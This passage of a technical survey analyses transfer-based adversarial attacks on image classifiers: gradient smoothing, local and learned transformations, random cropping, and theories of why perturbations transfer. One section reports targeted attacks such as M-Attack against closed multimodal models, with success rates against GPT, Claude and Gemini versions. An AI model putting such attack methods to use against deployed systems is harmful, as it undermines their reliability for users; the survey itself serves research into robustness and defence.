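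The other reason is that moving the blocks independently disrupts combinations of features. Suppose that perturbing either a dog's ear or its muzzle alone raises the surrogate's loss by 1, but perturbing both raises it by 6, because a later layer responds to the two features at their usual spacing. Shifting the whole image preserves the spacing and therefore the combined effect. Moving the blocks independently removes most of the extra 4, so the attack gains more from changes that work alone. A victim network may well lack the surrogate's response to that particular combination, in which case only the separate effects transfer.

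Both reasons are plausible, but the benchmark can't confirm them. Wang and colleagues conclude that local transformations improve on global ones. Yet the structure-invariant attack is only three points ahead of DEM, which resizes whole images, and the two attacks differ in other ways besides where they apply the transformations. Liu and Wang's displacement test is better evidence about alignment. BSR did much better than MI-FGSM in that test, but it used 20 times as many gradients.

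The results vary widely by victim. BSR fooled the transformer PiT on 79.9% of images and warping fooled it on 63.9%, but warping did better against HGD, randomised smoothing and DiffPure. Against DiffPure, the kernel method matched BSR (32.3% and 32.4%) and beat the structure-invariant attack (27.8%) with only one gradient per step. Smoothing is evidently more reliable than breaking up the arrangement of parts at producing the coarse patterns that survive DiffPure's added noise.

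Zhou and colleagues argue that existing attacks mostly keep the object in one place and so miss the network's behaviour at other positions. This criticism is overstated, since DIM moves the whole object and BSR moves its parts. Their own attack shrinks the image by up to 10%, pads it at a random position, flips it at random, and blends small copies of the image into some of its blocks. With 20 copies per step, they report better transfer than the structure-invariant attack and BSR. Because the attack also changes parts of the image separately, the improvement can't be attributed to position alone.

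### Learned and random combinations

An attacker can also combine many transformations. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that chooses from 100 operations in ten categories, including rotation, cropping and scaling. At each step, the attack makes ten copies of the image and applies two operations to each. It then adjusts the probability of choosing each operation according to how much the altered copies raise the surrogate's loss. The aim is to remove the dependence that matters most for that image at that step.

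Translation mattered little. Zhu and colleagues report that removing it along with mix-up (blending in another picture) lowered success by only 3.1%, whereas removing the scaling operations lowered it by 23.5%. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, raising the number of copies per step from one to 20 increased average success on nine other networks from 75.7% to 91.1%, but going to 50 added only 1.5 points.

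Choosing operations at random, instead of learning which to use, lowered success by at least 31 points for every surrogate. Yet OPS, by far the strongest attack in the table, chooses at random. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, built it from ordinary image augmentations, brightness scaling and DIM's resizing, applied alone or in chains. The attack adds random noise before each operation. If it draws Nₑ noise patterns and Nₚ operations for each, it computes NₚNₑ + 1 gradients per step. Guo and colleagues tried values from 1 to 30 for both, and setting both to 30 requires 901 gradients per step, or 9,010 for a ten-step attack.

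They explain OPS as a way to imitate unknown victims. A surrogate that receives a rotated or noisy image can count as a slightly different classifier, so an attack on many such variants resembles an attack on many models. They define the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses, and conclude that victims lie near the surrogate because all of them classify well. But two networks with the same average loss have a distance of zero even if they make entirely different mistakes and have unrelated gradients, so the definition motivates OPS but doesn't explain why its variants resemble real victims. Dong and colleagues' loss surfaces had the same weakness as evidence for equation 8.

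The attack needs copies that differ from one another but that the surrogate can still recognise, so heavier transformation isn't always better. When Yun and colleagues applied a set of augmentations one after another to the same image, Inception v3 recognised 21.0% of the resulting images, and perturbations transferred 26.1% of the time. Applying each augmentation to its own copy raised these figures to 82.4% and 88.9%.

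The number of gradients doesn't fully determine how well an attack transfers, either. Yun and colleagues' largest combination used 33 kinds of augmentation and 165 copies per step, and took 40 seconds per image. With a sample of 30 of those copies, the attack took 5.5 seconds and transferred about as well. Giving simpler attacks more copies barely improved them.

### Smoothing across steps instead of pixels

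Yun and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps by smoothing the gradient, meaning that averaging over augmented copies can make the gradients at successive attack steps more alike. This differs from smoothing with a kernel, which makes neighbouring pixels in one gradient more alike.

If a row of four pixels that wraps around has the gradient 4, −4, 4, −4 at two successive steps, the kernel ¼, ½, ¼ would erase the gradient even though it is steady over time. If the gradient is instead 2, 2, 2, 2 at one step and −2, −2, −2, −2 at the next, the kernel would change neither, and without momentum the second step would undo the first. Averaging the gradient over nearby copies of the image can remove this reversal if it comes from a quirk of the surrogate close to the current image.

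For Gaussian noise, Yun and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the averaged gradient can change. If the loss gradient is never longer than I, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then moving the image by a distance d changes the averaged gradient by at most

d · I · √(2/π) / σ

They print σ² in the denominator, but their own integral gives σ. Either way, more noise makes the gradient steadier.

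The limit is too loose to guarantee much in a real attack. One step of 1.6 brightness levels moves a 224 × 224 image a distance of about 621, so the limit allows the gradient to change by up to 495 · I/σ. Two gradients of length I can't differ by more than 2I anyway, so the limit is informative only if σ exceeds about 248 levels, nearly the whole brightness range. The proof extends to other kinds of smoothly distributed noise added to the image, but not to shifts, rotations or changes of colour.

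The empirical support therefore matters more. Using Inception v3 as the surrogate, Yun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients in a range of attacks. Attacks with steadier gradients tended to transfer better. But Gaussian noise gave the steadiest gradients and transferred slightly worse than a combination of six augmentations, so steadiness can't be the only factor. The attacks also used different numbers of copies, and averaging more random copies makes successive gradients more alike with any augmentation. Steadier gradient signs also push more pixels to the limit, so part of the benefit may come from larger perturbations.

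One of their most useful augmentations smooths the gradient across colour channels by converting the image to greyscale. The conversion replaces the three colour values at each pixel with a weighted sum, so the gradient through the grey copy has the same sign in all three channels. Adding greyscale copies to an attack that already combined resizing, brightness scaling and the kernel raised average transfer from 81.8% to 87.0% with Inception v3 as the source model, an improvement unrelated to alignment.

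### Random cropping and closed multimodal models

Multimodal models, which take both images and text, are a harder test when their weights are secret. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that their learned combinations fooled GPT-4V and Gemini almost every time in an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer counts as a success. Later studies mostly tried to make the model describe a particular other image.

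Random cropping became common in these targeted attacks in 2025. The attack generally compares changing crops of the picture with the target, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one framing. The title of the 2025 paper on M-Attack, one such method, gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

Yuan and colleagues tested M-Attack on newer models in 2026, alongside its successor and their own frequency-filtering attack, on 1,000 pairs of images.

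| Victim | M-Attack (2025) | M-Attack-V2 | Yuan and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 41.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 37.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 64.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 47.5% | 50.8% |

Newer models have since replaced all the closed models named here. By December 2026, the leading public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. M-Attack's much lower success rates in 2026 may mean that newer models resist it better, but the two sets of figures come from separate tests. Within about a year, improved attacks reversed much of the drop in success rates.

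Letting the victim model reason before answering made little difference to the attack's success. M-Attack succeeded on 23.0% of images against GPT-5.4 with reasoning, 45.6% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 26.8% against Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation corrupts the model's perception of the image, so its reasoning starts from an error.

It is harder to tell how much random cropping contributes. Four other attacks succeeded on at most 1% of images against every closed model in the table, but they differ from M-Attack in more than cropping, and Yuan and colleagues tested them on only 100 pairs. M-Attack's success rate fell to 1–2% against GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini when it used one surrogate instead of three. Cropping may make a perturbation depend less on its position, but here it achieved little with only one surrogate. Yuan and colleagues also argue that crops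 are partly redundant, because neighbouring parts of an image produce similar features and each crop mostly repeats the content of the whole picture.

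## What the perturbations show about the features classifiers use

Smoothed perturbations tolerate small shifts better than unsmoothed ones do, and they fool some defended models far more often. It is tempting to reason from this to the features inside classifiers:

1. A perturbation that survives shifts doesn't rely on exact pixel positions.
2. A perturbation that transfers acts on something that both the surrogate and the victim respond to.
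3. So smoothed perturbations expose coarse features that classifiers share.

The first two statements are roughly true, but the third doesn't follow from them. The word "coarse" appears in neither, and "something that both respond to" need not be a feature in any useful sense.

### Surviving a shift without being coarse

The coarseness comes from the kernel, which filters the gradient by spatial frequency, regardless of whether a pattern would still work after a shift. Suppose a classifier treats four-pixel stripes anywhere in a picture as evidence for "zebra", and stronger stripes as stronger evidence. Adding such stripes to a plain picture would push the classifier towards "zebra" wherever they were placed, but a 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel with σ = 2.33 would remove almost all of them. The same kernel would keep a broad bright patch that works only in the top left corner.

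Real networks also respond to fine patterns without exact alignment. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added waves of a single spatial frequency to images and recorded the error rate at each frequency. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The waves were strong, with a typical change of about 32 brightness levels, but they were computed without gradients. Yin and colleagues also chose each wave's sign at random, and reversing a wave's sign shifts it by half a cycle. On ImageNet, some such waves raised the error rate above 90%.

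### Predictive features that are easy to alter

The argument that transfer is evidence of shared features comes mainly from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image, within the size limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible.

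Suppose f is +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and the labels are also +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The average product of f and the label is then 1. If an attacker can move f by only 0.1, the average falls to 0.9, so the feature is robust. If the attacker can move it by 1.5, the average falls to −0.5. The feature still predicts the label of every clean image, but under attack it predicts the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call this a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training does not penalize such features, because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

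To show that these features exist in real photographs, they perturbed each training image until an ordinary network gave it a particular wrong label, and then relabelled the image to match. A cat perturbed towards "dog" still looks like a cat, but the new training set lists it as a dog. They trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels. They did this with wrong labels drawn at random for each image, and again with the same wrong label for every image of a class.

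| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed labels is the harder test. If every image that looks like a cat is labeled "dog", a network that learns from what people can see will classify clean cats as dogs and get nearly everything wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% on ten classes must therefore come largely from the perturbations.

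Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's perturbations. This correlation is expected if transfer depends on shared fragile features, but it covers only five architectures, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could produce both effects.

Several researchers published objections together in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation can also carry faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10's clean test images after training on the randomly relabelled set. Goh compares this with 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet accuracy. The leak looks more serious when compared with the CIFAR-10 accuracy of 63.3%. However, the same classifier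 reached only 6.8% with fixed labels, which is worse than guessing, so the objection does not undermine this harder test.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but rarely transfer to others. Each step pushed a ResNet-18 towards a wrong label while pushing ten other ResNet-18s towards the true one. At ε = 8, these perturbations succeeded 98.6% of the time on the attacked network and only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained ResNet-18. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the non-transferring perturbations, the network trained on the relabelled images classified 2.5% of clean images correctly. A network can evidently have its own flaws as well as fragile features it shares with others, and the attack determines which of these a perturbation exploits.

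Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in a joint reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They said they had never meant that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, since networks learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer. That is reasonable, although the construction works against whatever the ten other networks respond to, so part of the link comes from the construction itself. Another of Nakkiran's results fits their account less well. With ordinary PGD perturbations at ε = 8 and fixed wrong labels, the new network gave clean images their true label 23.7% of the time and the wrong label paired with their visible content in training 40.4% of the time. The visible features therefore influenced it more than the perturbations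 did. With an L2 limit the order reversed, to 33.2% for the true label and 27.3% for the wrong one.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify clean images from a completely mislabelled training set of unperturbed images. The relabelling experiment might therefore be a case of a network learning from another network's errors. The joint reply is that this still requires the errors to contain features that work on new images, which was the original claim.

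Later papers have narrowed the claim further. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features are small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than strange statistical patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just predict labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

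So transfer is decent evidence that a perturbation acts on something predictive. But none of these experiments used the smoothing kernel. A direct test would repeat the relabelling with TI-FGSM or TI-DIM perturbations and fixed wrong labels. If a new network trained on the relabelled images did well on clean ones, the smoothed patterns would have to contain predictive features. Even so, this wouldn't show that two networks share these features more than the fine ones the kernel removed.

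### Sensitivity at different frequencies

Photographs contain information about their labels at both ends of the frequency range. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was still above 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and it reached 50% when only fine detail remained, too faint for people to make out without enhancement. The experiment shows that classifiers can use either kind of information, but these networks had nothing else to learn from, so it doesn't show whether ordinary classifiers do.

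In the CIFAR-10 test with single waves, adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. Yin and colleagues also tested random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on images with lowered contrast, which is mostly a coarse change. At the most severe setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

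This helps explain why smoothing works on defended models. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 using its own gradients. Low-frequency perturbations were about as effective against it as against NASNet, an undefended network, while unrestricted perturbations were much more effective against NASNet. They then put the preprocessing steps of the four best 2017 defences in front of the adversarially trained network. These steps gave almost no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations, and the winning denoiser gave none.

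A defended model can respond to coarse patterns simply because its training and preprocessing have blocked the finer ones. Sharma and colleagues found that removing high frequencies from perturbations did not improve transfer between undefended networks, as it should have if coarse features were what classifiers most have in common.

"Low frequency" is also a loose term. Sharma and colleagues' low band includes waves that repeat every five pixels. One cycle of an eight-pixel wave spans a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image but less than 3% of a 299-pixel image, so bands from the two datasets aren't comparable.

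Perturbations can also share a frequency band without sharing a feature. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. This made it more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The fog and the noise had the same average spectrum but were otherwise quite different. Even two waves of the same frequency have zero correlation if one is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the other.

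Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, heavily blurred clean and perturbed images, then gradually restored the higher frequencies. They computed each network's perturbations from its own gradients. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the heavily blurred images was nearly the same with and without the perturbation. As the detail returned, accuracy on perturbed images rose to around 40% and then fell to zero. For three transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, the perturbation lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points even when only the low frequencies were present.

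In the 2026 benchmark, smoothing a ResNet-50's gradient made its perturbations less effective on the transformers Swin and PiT. Smoothing should have made them especially effective on transformers if all classifiers shared the same coarse features, so the coarse patterns that fool a transformer must differ from those that remain in ResNet-50's gradient after smoothing. They may differ in phase, the position of a wave's crests. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, cites experiments with frequency-selective attacks in which vision transformers relied strongly on low-frequency phase. A smoothed perturbation can have the right frequencies for such a network and still have its crests in the wrong places.

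Other measurements also suggest that no single frequency band is universal. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, transformed input gradients into the frequency domain and found that a model's sensitivity depends on its dataset, training method and architecture. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares PGD perturbations for three ImageNet models. Those for an ordinary ViT-B/16 had more energy at middle frequencies than those for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 or a classifier built on a diffusion model.

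### Texture and shape

The coarse features that classifiers use are not necessarily shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

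Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more robust to most distortions, but less robust to blur. They suggest this is because the paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies. Whatever the reason, a network can favour shape and still depend on fine detail, because the edges that define an outline also contain high frequencies.

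Texture can be coarse. The patches on a giraffe are much wider than the stripes that a 15 by 15 kernel removes. A network can also classify many images using only local information. Geirhos and colleagues tested one that classifies an image from patches 9 pixels wide, without using their arrangement. The true label was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A smoothed perturbation could fool such a network by changing the colour of many small areas while leaving every outline intact.

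Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the texture in the mixed pictures often included bits of shape and filled the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage with networks that add up evidence from the whole image. People, meanwhile, answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

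A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture but preserved edges. It kept 83% when researchers cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. With the 6 by 6 grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, so the weakness isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

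The 28% figure may overstate the dependence on shape, because shuffling 36 tiles also creates a grid of artificial edges that an older training recipe would not have prepared the network for. The sample is also unusual, since Burgert and colleagues chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 classified them with very high confidence.

Neither study establishes what a smoothed perturbation changes. In a 224-pixel image, each tile of the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling destroys structure larger than that. The usual kernel mainly removes patterns that repeat every dozen pixels or less. Patches of fur, eyes, wheel rims and parts of outlines fall between these sizes, and a smoothed perturbation could affect any of them.

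### Interference between features in superposition

A more recent explanation of transfer relies on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them share neurons. Activating one feature then slightly changes the readings of others. Under this explanation, a perturbation can transfer without adding or removing any one recognisable feature.

In a small example, an input contains evidence for four classes, A to D, in the amounts 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct label is the class with the most evidence. A network can store only two numbers, so it stores A − C and B − D and uses them as the scores for A and B. The scores are 0.4 and 0.3, so the network correctly outputs A.

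An attacker now changes each amount by 0.03, lowering A and D and raising B and C. The evidence for A, B, C and D becomes 0.47, 0.43, 0.13 and 0.07. The correct label is still A, but the stored scores for A and B are 0.34 and 0.36, so the network answers B. Half of the shift toward B came from the changes to C and D, which are irrelevant to the choice between A and B.

Whether this perturbation transfers to another network depends on how that network pairs the classes. If it also stores A − C and B − D, it makes the same mistake. If it stores A − D and B − C, the changes cancel and the scores stay at 0.40 and 0.30.

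*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of experiment with small trained networks. When the input features were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and perturbations transferred between networks 5% of the time. When correlations in the data made every network arrange the features in nearly the same way, transfer rose to 98%. When the hidden layer had room for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial perturbations.

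They also trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer before the classification step. They compared each perturbation's effect on the classes not directly involved in the attack with the effect predicted from the overlap between classes. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but accuracy on clean images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was only 0.16. The mechanism is clearest in networks too inaccurate to be useful, although strong weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer.

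In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial perturbations. In small networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, they measured superposition only indirectly, by training a second network to reconstruct ResNet-18's activations from a few features at a time. The reconstruction error was lower for adversarially trained versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition, but adversarial training could also simplify activations in other ways. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the formula for such an attack doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues likewise claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause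 it.

On this account, two networks may both respond to a perturbation because they store many features in similar arrangements, and the perturbation slightly changes dozens of them at once. Smoothing would then limit the attack to features that respond to coarse patterns, but transfer would not identify any one of them as the feature the networks share.

### How shift-invariance can reduce robustness

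*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which classifiers share a coarse but poor feature. The paper starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The classifier is required to give an image the same label after every circular shift.

Over all possible shifts, each pixel value meets each weight exactly once. For an image x with d pixels and weights w, the average score over the shifts is therefore

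(sum of w) · (sum of x) / d

A linear classifier's score, averaged over all shifted copies of an image, depends only on the image's average brightness. If every shifted copy of the first class scores above the threshold and every shifted copy of the second scores below it, their averages fall on the same sides. The two classes must then differ in average brightness, and the classifier can't use anything else to separate them. The margin, which is the gap between the classes measured at right angles to the boundary, is widest when all pixels have the same weight. It then equals the smallest difference in total pixel value between an image in one class and an image in the other, divided by √d, where d is the number of pixels.

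In a simple example, two images of 28 by 28 pixels are grey except for one pixel in the same place, which is white in one image and black in the other. Grey is 0, white is +1 and black is −1. A linear classifier that needn't be shift-invariant can use that pixel alone, which gives a margin of 2. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the pixel grey, a change with an L2 length of 1.

A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the sum of an image's pixels, which is +1 for the image with the white dot and −1 for the other. The margin is 2/√784, or about 0.07. Darkening every pixel of the first image by 1/784 brings its sum to zero. This change has an L2 length of 1/28, or about 0.036, and leaves the white dot as visible as before. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the length falls to 1/224.

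This perturbation fits the argument about coarse shared features. It is the same at every pixel, so neither a circular shift nor smoothing changes it, and it fools every shift-invariant linear classifier with this boundary. It exposes average brightness, a feature that is useful and non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The classifiers share this feature because a shift-invariant linear classifier can use no other, and the perturbation doesn't show how they might recognise a dot.

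A nonlinear classifier could avoid the problem by adding the brightest and darkest pixel values, which gives +1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one, wherever the dot is. An attacker would need a change of about 0.71 to reach the boundary, whatever the image's size. But Singla and colleagues prove that a simple convolutional network with global average pooling, in the limit of infinite width, learns a different invariant rule and separates the two images by average brightness. A real trained network was about as fragile as this result predicts.

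Their cleanest test on real data used MNIST and a network with one convolutional layer, and changed only the amount of circular padding, which controls how shift-invariant the network is. As padding increased from none to the maximum, the share of digits that kept their predicted label after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and the more invariant networks were easier to fool.

Tests on larger networks agree but are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, ResNets gave shifted images the same label more than 75% of the time, compared with 35% for AlexNet and 29% for a network without convolutions. The ResNets were more accurate on clean images but lost accuracy faster under attack. On ImageNet, two vision transformers were less consistent under shifts than two ResNets but more robust to attack. These networks differ in many other ways, and *In Transformer We Trust?* notes that early claims about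 robust transformers often rested on unfair comparisons with smaller convolutional networks. Singla and colleagues removed one difference by using transformers and ResNets pretrained on the same data.

Shift invariance doesn't always make a network easier to fool. Singla and colleagues also generated two classes of waves, one with odd numbers of cycles and one with even. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so the shifted copies of the two classes stay well apart. With the smallest dataset, fooling the shift-invariant network took an average L2 change of 0.272, compared with 0.129 for a fully connected one. When the classes consisted of random patterns instead, the figures were 0.033 and 0.113.

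Shift-invariance and robustness to perturbations are therefore different properties. A classifier that gives the same answer wherever an object stands may still change its answer when every pixel gets slightly darker. Improving one property can help or harm the other. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's anti-aliased networks resisted small perturbations better than ordinary ones did, but in the MNIST tests by Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, adversarial training made a network much worse at handling shifts.
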